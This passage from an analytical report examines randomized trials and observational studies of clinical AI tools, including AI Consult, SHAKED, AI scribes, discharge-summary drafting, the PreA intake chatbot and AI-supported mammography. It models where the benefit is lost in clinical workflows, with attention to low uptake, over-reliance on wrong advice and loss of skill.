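| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,000 |

The last row is roughly what we should expect from the 2025 results. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the errors AI Consult prevented were as harmful as the rest, preventing 13% of treatment errors would prevent 13% of failures and lower the rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. But some patients get worse despite perfect treatment, so the reduction would be smaller unless the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors. The red alerts are supposed to do that, but nobody has shown that they do.

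Hospitalization and death are rarer than treatment failure. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers considered extending the trial to measure such events but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a 2% failure rate in the control group, and they observed 2.0%. In their paper, they partly blame the imprecision on a lower failure rate than expected, but it was the tool's benefit that they had overestimated.

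### What the result rules out

If 2.0% of patients fail without the tool, the odds ratio's interval of 0.55 to 1.08 corresponds to anything from 9 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to almost 2 more. Halving the failure rate would mean an odds ratio of 0.49, just outside the interval, so the trial gives fairly good evidence against the large effect it was designed to find. It does not rule out a slight increase in failures, or a reduction of a quarter or even two fifths.

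The researchers' best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The interval, which comes from a separate statistical model, runs from 13 fewer to 1 more. If 5 is right, Penda would prevent about 2,000 failures a year over its 400,000 visits, at roughly $8 each in GPT-4o fees. On this evidence, a clinic could reasonably keep such a cheap tool if it does not slow the staff down, but could not honestly advertise it as proven to help patients recover.

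The trial's summary also describes AI Consult as safe, a stronger claim than the data support. The panel attributed none of the serious events to the tool, and 14 patients in the tool group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. But with so few events, the uncertainty interval runs from 70% lower odds of death or hospitalization with the tool to almost double the odds. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that finding no difference doesn't show that care with the tool is equally safe.

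Several features of the trial could have made the tool's effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere. The control group was already good, because Penda audits its clinicians regularly and has used simpler computer reminders for years. Officers with and without the tool also worked side by side and could learn from one another. One clinician in the 2025 study mentioned a "ripple effect" on colleagues who did not have the tool.

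The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, in almost the same set of clinics, so some officers in its control group had probably just used AI Consult for eleven weeks. Officers seem to have learned from using it. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which their first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Officers who had learned to avoid common mistakes would keep avoiding them after losing access. This learning cannot have erased the difference between the trial's groups entirely, since the records still differed in quality, but it is a reason to expect a larger effect among staff who have never used such a tool.

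### SHAKED and the problem of declining use

AI Consult checks every visit automatically. In an Israeli emergency department, physicians had to open a tool called SHAKED themselves, and they did so less and less. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. SHAKED combines several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments. For four weeks, physicians in one of two parallel units could use it while those in the other worked as usual, and the researchers followed 1,138 patients.

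Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled suggestions from SHAKED appropriate, but the share of physicians using it fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with specialists took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but chance could explain the difference.

Physicians also used SHAKED less as their shifts wore on, with the odds that they would open it falling by 28% for each additional hour at work. A physician who opens the tool for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% four hours later. Tiredness within shifts does not explain why use also fell from week to week, since physicians start each shift rested, though Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have decided that the suggestions were seldom worth the time. They used it more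 readily for radiology consultations, where they presumably found it more useful.

Low use makes any benefit harder to detect. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes whenever a physician opened it, and physicians opened it for half their patients, the average saving would be 10 minutes per patient. A hospital pays for access, and the effect of access is averaged over all visits, including those in which nobody looked at the advice.

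Use does not always decline, since Penda's clinicians used the old button more over time. Penda trained its staff repeatedly and offered a shorter form of the advice, which soon became the most popular. After eight months, though, its officers still used the button in fewer than half of visits. Running the check automatically puts the advice on the screen, but the red alerts in the trial show that officers may still not act on it.

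### Observational studies and randomized trials

SHAKED's developers have made larger claims for it. *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports their claim that the tool shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes in its first six months of use. These figures may cover different patients and different parts of the visit than the study in *Nature Medicine*. But if they come from comparing waits before and after the hospital introduced the tool, a quieter season or additional staff could have produced the same improvement.

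Comparing two units over the same weeks controls for season, but not for differences between the units. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry entry, apparently for this study, that describes it as observational, not randomized. If the unit with SHAKED had sicker patients or fewer nurses, that could have hidden a real time saving. The equal lengths of stay are therefore weaker evidence of no effect than they would be in a randomized trial.

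Observational studies are well suited to other questions. Usage logs can show whether staff open a tool, and expert reviewers can judge its advice, without a control group. These methods cost little and can reveal a serious problem early. A hospital that sees use fall by half in a month does not need a trial to know that it should not expect much benefit.

It is much less informative to compare visits where clinicians chose to use a tool with visits where they didn't. Clinicians at Penda often pressed the old button for difficult cases. Those patients would probably have done worse than others even if the advice was excellent, so a simple comparison would have made the tool look harmful.

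Random assignment removes this kind of bias, but it does not make rare outcomes easier to study. One option is to test a tool on more seriously ill patients. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of studies of many kinds of AI, describes an American study of decision support for pneumonia in which the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool. The study included 6,848 patients, fewer than the AI Consult trial, but pneumonia kills far more often than the complaints that bring most people to a primary care clinic. The result is for one disease and a different tool, so it does not show whether a general assistant like AI Consult saves lives.

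Such studies are still scarce. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies and found that only eight had tested a tool live or prospectively, most of them at a single center. Yet hospitals often give new software to some staff before others, and choosing the first group at random, as Penda did in 2025, adds little to the cost. A hospital that does this within each department, and runs the model for everyone else without showing them its output, can learn within months whether its clinicians act on the advice and make fewer errors. It would usually have to pool its results with many other hospitals to learn whether fewer patients die.

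## Examining clinical tasks that the exams leave out

AI Consult and SHAKED advise clinicians on diagnosis and treatment, which licensing exams also test. But clinicians spend much of the day on other work, such as writing up visits, asking new patients the same opening questions, and reading scans that are nearly all normal. MedQA doesn't test these tasks, so relying on its scores can lead people to underestimate a model's benefit as easily as to overestimate it. Two of the studies below used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that a buyer ranking models by exam score would have passed over.

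### Writing the visit note

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of the scribes or work as usual for two months. They kept the three groups similar in burnout, clinic days per week and time spent on notes.

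| Change compared with usual care (95% interval) | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to 5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (scale of 0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to 0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (scale of 0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to 0.01) |

Only Nabla clearly saved time. Physicians used it in 29.5% of their visits, but the 9.5% reduction in writing time is an average over all visits. If Nabla changed nothing in the other visits, it cut writing time by about a third in the visits where physicians used it, though they may have chosen the visits with the longest notes. Physicians used DAX Copilot slightly more often than Nabla, in 33.5% of visits, so low use doesn't explain why it saved so little time.

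Users of both products rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts, and their answers averaged close to "occasionally". They could not report errors they had overlooked, so the true rate may be higher. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

A second randomized trial, at the University of Wisconsin, found a larger time saving. Groups of clinicians started using a scribe on different dates. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that time spent on documentation fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and that clinicians were less exhausted. But the overall evidence is still thin. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations, with an interval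 from −1.10 to 0.61.

Users tend to overestimate how much time an AI scribe saves them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, software logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants reported saving hours a week. Reports of lower burnout also need some caution. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days of getting a scribe, but the study had no control group.

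### Discharge summaries

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a summary telling the patient's family doctor what happened and what to do next. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes how Kathleen Goldsmith and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on this task, using the records of 1,294 hospital stays. For half of the stays, the model wrote a summary from the electronic record, and for the rest, the researchers used the summary a hospital doctor had written at the time. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged them without knowing whether the model or a doctor had written each one. They would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the doctors' summaries.

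The model's summaries also looked safer. The reviewers gave 26.2% of them a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the doctors' summaries (Yesil, 2026, *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*). For the follow-up plan, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

The study compares the model alone with doctors alone, as a benchmark with human scores would. Yesil calls it a trial, but no doctor on a ward received a draft, so it did not measure the effect of access to the model. It is a much better benchmark than an exam, because the task and the records are real. Still, reviewers who work from the record cannot credit a doctor for knowing something nobody wrote down. The typical stay was also only three days, so the records to summarize were fairly short.

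The comparison also depends on the quality of the physicians' summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared a model's summary with a physician's for each of 292 patients at a Dutch academic hospital. The total scores did not differ, but the model's summaries were more concise and less complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

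A ten-week pilot at Stanford tested model-drafted discharge summaries in live use with 11 physicians. They used the model's text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). They reported less burnout, but the time they saved was modest compared with how much easier the work felt, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). A doctor who signs a summary is responsible for every line of it, so even a good draft takes time to check.

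### Taking a history before a specialist visit

In the Oxford trial, laypeople decided what to tell a chatbot and often left out important facts. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that instead asks the patient questions and gives the answers to a specialist. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist knows almost nothing about them in advance. PreA questions the patient by voice or text for about nine turns, then writes a report with the history, up to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests.

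The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from a staff member, or see a specialist without using it. The 111 specialists came from 24 fields. Before each visit, the specialist read either PreA's report on the patient's phone or a slip with only the patient's age and sex.

| Average minutes per patient | Without PreA | PreA alone |
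|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to the chatbot | 0 | 3.51 |
| Specialist reads the report or slip | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 |
| Specialist's total | 4.48 | 3.39 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% interval 22.7 to 34.8). Including reading time, specialists saved about 24%, or a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent about two minutes more in total, though most of them would have been in a waiting room anyway. Patients who had help from staff did no better than those who used PreA alone, even though about one participant in seven had a primary school education or less.

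Specialists in the trial also saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. This difference is less reliable because the specialists were not assigned at random, and it is rather large for the time saved. The trial had about 12 PreA patients per specialist. Even if a specialist saw all of them in one shift, the time saved would allow only about three more patients.

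The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on time. Specialists rated the report's help with coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the slip. But Basu (2026) points out in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that almost any structured report would score higher than a slip with an age and a sex on it. Patients rated communication with the doctor 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without, but they knew whether they had used it.

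A panel of four physicians, who did not know the source of each text, also scored PreA's reports far above the specialists' notes, for example 4.49 against 2.49 on diagnosis. But the scores included visits for which the specialist had written nothing, and Tao and colleagues had used the same panel while developing PreA. The trial also did not check diagnoses against a reliable standard. When a visit had both a report and specialist's notes, the two seldom disagreed. Basu adds that shortening a four-and-a-half-minute visit is not obviously good for the patient.

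The chatbot's performance depended on its design as well as the underlying model. Tao and colleagues had first tried training the chatbot further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. This version copied the shortcuts of hurried doctors. With simulated patients, it scored much lower and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases that needed one.

### Deciding how many radiologists read a scan

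The largest trial of AI taking over part of a clinical task, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, tested software that detects cancer in images, not a language model. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although they find no cancer in more than 99% of the women screened. In one group of the trial, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

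This rule cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Yet radiologists found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with about the same rate of false alarms.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then examined interval cancers, the ones that screening missed and that came to light before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and 1.18 is just inside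 that limit.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Readers may take this to mean that radiologists with AI missed far fewer cancers, but the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) give a different picture:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
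| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared during the two years of follow-up. Chance may account for some of the difference. The other extra cancers might have appeared later, in which case finding them early may save lives, or they might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or diagnoses of harmless cancers. The reduction in radiologists' work is therefore much better established than the benefit to women.

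### The chart summaries that doctors ignored

Doctors often look through a patient's earlier notes before a visit, and the record software company Epic sells a tool that summarizes them. UCLA's registry entry, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a test of the tool with 284 outpatient physicians before a planned rollout to the whole health system. A randomly chosen half had the tool for 90 days in early 2026. Lukac, who led the earlier scribe trial, was one of the researchers.

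Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that physicians interacted with 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software produced. The share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, and 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or other limitations. Yet task load fell by 27.4 points on the 400-point scale, and work exhaustion fell by 0.24 points.

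These improvements are nearly as large as those with Nabla, although physicians interacted with fewer than one summary a day on average. Perhaps they were reassured to know that a summary was there if they ran short of time. It is at least as likely that they answered the surveys more favorably because they knew they had been given a helpful tool. If so, the same tendency could have inflated the scribes' effect on burnout, and a hospital should trust the measured time more than the survey answers.

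### Taking over a step or advising on it

The tools seem to save more time when they remove more of the clinician's work. The mammography software's score removes most second readings, which cut total readings by 44%. PreA covers questions that the specialist would otherwise have to ask, and it saved 24% of the specialist's time. A scribe replaces typing but leaves the doctor with a draft to check, and it cut note-writing time by 10% or less. The chart summary saved almost no time, and it removes no step that a careful doctor can be sure of skipping. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only a few trials that used different measures.

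For each task, the time a tool saves a clinician is roughly

time to do the step − (time to check the output + time to correct it).

PreA shortens the consultation by 1.27 minutes and adds 0.18 minutes of reading for the specialist. A doctor can check a scribe's draft against a conversation that has just ended, but a chart summary is harder to check. Its links to the original notes, which Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes, help a doctor confirm details that the summary mentions. To find out what it left out, the doctor has to read the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

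How much extra effort a tool requires from clinicians matters less than one might expect. Epic's summaries and AI Consult both ran automatically, yet physicians ignored most of the summaries, and officers often left the record unchanged after AI Consult ran. Scribes saved time even though physicians used them in only about a third of visits. Automatic delivery probably helps when clinicians need the output anyway, as they did with PreA's report.

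Having a model take over a step of clinical work doesn't help if the model does it poorly. Some hospitals have a model draft whole replies to patients' messages. In an analysis of more than 146,000 such conversations, the drafts often missed the clinical context, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that they could add editing work. A doctor who has to look up the context and rewrite the reply would have finished sooner without the draft.

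Advice can also work well without replacing anything. In a 685-patient trial described by Sánchez, software pointed out possible growths during colonoscopy, and doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients, up from 40.4%. Sánchez concludes that AI helps with bounded detection tasks and has not been shown to help with open-ended reasoning. This distinction fits the mammography trial, where the marks on the images may have caused some of the extra detections, but it doesn't explain the results for scribes or PreA. The effort of checking the AI's output explains more of these results. A doctor can judge a marked spot within seconds, whereas checking advice to reconsider a diagnosis may require another conversation with the patient, or a test.

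Software that takes over a clinical step also carries a risk that advice does not, because a doctor can ignore a chart summary and give the usual care. If software wrongly sends a mammogram to a single reader, that radiologist may miss a cancer that a second one would have caught. The Swedish researchers therefore followed the women for two years and set a limit in advance on how many more interval cancers they would accept. PreA's trial had no comparable measure of harm, so a hospital that adopts a similar chatbot would need to track missed diagnoses and return visits itself.

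## Finding the step in the workflow where the benefit is lost

When a tool gives advice and a clinician decides what to do, the advice helps a patient only if seven conditions hold: the clinician would otherwise have made an error, the record contains the facts that reveal it, the clinician consults the tool, the tool's advice is right, the clinician follows it, the recommended action is possible, and the action changes what happens to the patient. A hospital with disappointing results can look for the condition that fails most often, and a buyer can estimate how much a better model would add.

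### A chain of seven links

The shares in the middle column are invented. The findings on the right are real, and show that each link can break.

| Link | Invented share | A finding about this link |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician would have made an error | 20% of visits | Reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of Penda's visits without AI Consult |
| The record contains the needed facts | 80% | In 16 of 30 Oxford conversations, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition |
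| The clinician consults the tool | 60% | Physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% in four weeks |
| The advice is right | 90% | The tool in ALLIANCE put the correct diagnosis first in only a third of cases |
| The clinician follows the advice | 50% | GPT-4 alone outscored physicians by 16 points in 2024, but Goh and colleagues estimated that access to it raised their scores by only 2 |
| The action is possible | 100% | Penda's officers classified 3,025 trial patients as at risk of diabetes, but only 166 had a test |
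| The action changes the outcome | 5% of errors | AI Consult improved the recorded treatment plans, with no clear fall in treatment failures |

The diabetes figures come from the AI Consult trial, in which Agweyu and colleagues also found that only 59 of 285 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of the others may have had good reason to wait, such as needing a second measurement or trying a change of diet first. Others may have been unable to pay for a test or a drug, which better advice on the officer's screen wouldn't change.

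With the invented shares, the proportion of visits in which the tool averts an error is

0.20 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.0432,

or about 4.3 errors per 100 visits. If 5% of those errors would have harmed the patient, the tool prevents 2.2 harms per 1,000 visits.

Now suppose the hospital buys a model whose advice is right 99% of the time instead of 90%. The new model would make a tenth as many mistakes on an exam, but the number of harms prevented rises only from 2.2 to 2.4. If the hospital keeps the old model and gets clinicians to consult it in 90% of visits, up from 60%, the number rises to 3.2. Because the shares multiply, raising any one of them from 60% to 90% increases the benefit by half, while improving accuracy that is already 90% can increase it by at most a ninth.

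### Links that depend on one another

Multiplying the shares is exact if each one covers only the cases that passed every earlier link. The 90%, for example, should be the model's accuracy in visits where the clinician would have erred, the facts were in the record and the clinician consulted the tool. A buyer usually knows only the model's accuracy over all cases. Using that figure assumes the links are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the chance of passing the next.

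This assumption is often wrong, and usually makes the tool look better than it is. A clinician may miss a diagnosis because nobody asked the right question, and then the record lacks the answer too. Models also tend to do worse on the cases that clinicians find hard. If the record contains the facts in only 60% of the visits with errors, and the model is right in 70% of those visits, the tool prevents 2.5 errors per 100 visits instead of 4.3.

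Dependence between steps can also increase the benefit. Penda's officers tended to press the old button for difficult cases, where errors are probably more common. If a tool mostly catches dangerous errors, more than 5% of the errors it prevents would have harmed someone.

The share of advice that clinicians follow is especially easy to misjudge. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians saw a list of diagnoses from an AI system. They chose a diagnosis on the list in 84.2% of visits and the system's first suggestion in 60.9%. But they would have chosen many of these diagnoses anyway, and the review notes that agreement with the system does not show that a diagnosis was accurate. Advice that corrects an error always contradicts the clinician, so a hospital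 needs to know how often such advice changes the clinician's mind.

To find where the benefit is lost, a hospital has to record what the clinician would have done without the tool. Everett and colleagues did this by asking some physicians to answer before they saw the model's analysis. A hospital could do the same for a sample of visits and have experts review the first and final decisions. In the example, the tool gives correct advice that contradicts a clinician's error in 8.6 of every 100 visits. About 100 of these cases, or roughly 1,200 visits, are enough to estimate how often clinicians follow such advice, to within 10 percentage points. A trial would need far more visits to detect a modest fall in treatment failure.

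The step where the most benefit is lost can differ between sites that use the same software. Agweyu and colleagues report that in September 2024, Penda's officers used the button in 80.6% of visits at the Kangemi clinic and 44.7% at Zimmerman. Encouraging officers to use the tool more could achieve a lot at Zimmerman but much less at Kangemi.

### Wrong advice

The chain so far includes only errors that the tool prevents. A tool also causes errors when clinicians accept wrong advice and make mistakes they would have avoided alone, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. A clinician who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake unaided, so *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tests whether physicians submit the system's wrong diagnosis more often when they can see it.

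For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases in mid-2025. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to question a model's output. Each could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

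*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of those cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the junction between nerve and muscle. In the altered advice, the suggested diagnosis was ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, supported by an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case. A physician who checked the advice against the case could have noticed that the test was missing.

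Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The most likely diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice must have been right in only about 62% of the altered cases, 29 points below the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, so the loss among physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

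But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and no group worked without the model. Physicians given flawed advice lost the help a correct answer would have provided, and some were also misled. Only being misled counts as over-reliance, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. If physicians working alone would also have solved 62% of the altered cases, the wrong advice did no harm on average.

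A study that did measure unaided performance suggests that some of the harm is real. Bihorac describes a 2023 experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased predictions from an AI model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on helped little.

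### How much over-reliance takes back

In the invented example, clinicians would have been right in 80% of visits and consult the tool in 60% of them. Suppose the tool's advice is wrong in 10% of those consultations. The share of visits in which the tool causes an error is then

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.10 × (share of wrong advice that clinicians accept).

If they accept a quarter of it, the tool causes 1.2 errors per 100 visits, and if they accept half, 2.4. The table shows the errors prevented minus the errors caused, assuming that both kinds are equally likely to cause harm.

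| Harms prevented per 1,000 visits | Ignoring errors the tool causes | Clinicians accept a quarter of wrong advice | Clinicians accept half of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy raised from 90% to 99% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Consultation raised from 60% to 90% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Over-reliance changes which investment is better. More accurate advice barely raises the number of errors averted but removes nine tenths of the errors the tool causes. More frequent consultation increases both the errors averted and the errors caused. A hospital should therefore work on getting clinicians to use the tool if they readily spot bad advice, but it would gain more from a better model if they accept half of the bad advice.

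The harms to subtract include wrong diagnoses, needless tests, and the time clinicians spend reading advice that changes nothing.

### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, an October 2026 report, describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human.

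If that holds more widely, the label has little effect on how much good advice physicians reject, so relabeling a tool would not help much, and a warning that advice comes from AI would not protect patients when the advice is wrong. In an earlier experiment, described in Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, researchers showed physicians chest X-rays with correct or incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. Varying the label and the quality of the advice separately matters because a study that uses only good advice can make any amount of trust look sensible.

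Clinicians don't always learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. The Russian site Medical Insider reports on two online experiments by Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute, with 223 physicians in total. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven value. An AI system classified each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond. The physicians decided on treatment, then learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the classification even though the outcomes contradicted it. In one experiment, participants failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

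The participants had little else to rely on, since none of them had experience of the disease or the drug. A doctor treating a familiar infection would have more reason to doubt bad advice. Still, feedback in real practice is much slower and less complete than in these experiments. Many patients never come back, and most get better whatever the doctor does.

Qazi's trial can't show how well training, the obvious remedy, works. As Bihorac notes, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial shows only that 20 hours of teaching did not fully protect physicians.

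### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a tool for long enough may get worse at working without it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this possibility for AI Consult, citing *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). That study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients beforehand and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward.

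Chance alone would not easily produce a difference of 6 percentage points. But nobody randomized the patients or the doctors, and the comparison covers only three months on each side. If the centers became busier, or used the software for patients more likely to have growths, detection without it could have fallen even though the doctors were as skilled as before. The study is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without the software, but it is not strong evidence of how much skill they lose. The result also may not apply to written advice, because the software in the study reads images.

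AI Consult offers some evidence of the opposite effect. During the 2025 rollout, officers who saw its alerts wrote first drafts that triggered fewer alerts over time. The timing of the advice may explain the difference. AI Consult comments on what an officer has already written, so the officer still has to think first, while the colonoscopy software marks a growth before the doctor has had a chance to find it. No trial has tested this explanation.

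Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, also worries that clinicians' ability to think without help may decline. According to a Hebrew report by Ynet, Shelly suggested at a conference that designers leave one step of each decision to the doctor. This might preserve skill, but it would save less time, and a doctor in a hurry could complete the step without much thought.

Skill loss would also distort later measurements. Suppose a hospital uses a tool for two years, then randomly withdraws it from half its doctors. If those doctors have forgotten how to manage without it, they will do much worse than the others, and the tool will seem to help a lot. But earlier use of the tool would have helped cause some of their errors. To detect this, the hospital needs to know how its doctors performed before they started using the tool.

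### What made earlier decision support work

Long before language models, hospitals had software that advised clinicians. Most of it used simple rules, for example to remind them that a patient was due for a vaccine. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 studies of such systems and found that the systems improved practice in 68% of them. The review then looked for features that the successful systems shared.

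Four features independently predicted whether a system improved practice: it delivered advice automatically as part of the clinician's normal work, recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, gave the advice when and where the clinician was deciding, and used a computer to generate it. Of 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

The features mostly strengthen two links. Automatic delivery means clinicians don't have to remember to consult the tool, and a specific, timely recommendation is easier to follow. The review did not compare systems by how often their advice was right, and accuracy was seldom the problem with simple reminders, so the review doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

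AI Consult has all four features, and its results fit this history fairly well. It clearly improved what officers wrote in the record. The review measured success mainly by what clinicians did, so the high success rate it reported is no reason to expect more patients to recover.

Kawamoto and colleagues also found experimental support for asking clinicians to give a reason when they reject advice. Clinicians only had to acknowledge AI Consult's red alerts. Requiring a reason might have helped, since the reviewing physicians disagreed with most decisions to ignore an alert or follow it only in part. But this requirement would also make wrong advice harder to reject, so it suits a tool that is nearly always right and could be harmful with a less accurate one.

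### Whether newer models would change the results

Many of the trials used models that developers have since surpassed. Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A developer could reasonably object that the trials measured the limits of old models and that current ones would help far more.

The objection is strong for tools like the one in ALLIANCE, which was no more accurate than the physicians. A better model would fix the step that failed. It would also cause fewer errors, and in the example that reduction matters more than the additional errors it would prevent.

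The objection is weaker for AI Consult. Physicians judged about 92% of its red-alert advice safe and appropriate, so even a perfect model could raise that share by only about 8 percentage points. But officers fully followed only about a fifth of the advice. A newer model would probably also catch some errors that GPT-4o never flagged, but its alerts would go to the same officers, who left much of the good advice unused.

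Some steps in the workflow depend partly on the model. A model that prompts for missing facts can make the record more complete, and clinicians may trust and consult a model more if it raises fewer false alarms. The model does not affect whether a patient can afford a drug. It also does not affect the share of primary care errors that lead to serious harm, which is small.

Better models could even make clinicians less careful. In Qazi's trial, half of the advice in one group was wrong, so those physicians had several chances to become suspicious. A model that errs once in 100 cases gives a doctor very little practice in catching errors, and the rare error may come with a convincing explanation. Clinicians might then accept a larger share of the wrong advice, though they would see much less of it. In the example, the more accurate tool would still be better. At 99% accuracy, it would cause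 only about 0.5 errors per 100 visits even if clinicians accepted all of its wrong advice, compared with 2.4 at 90% accuracy if they accepted half.

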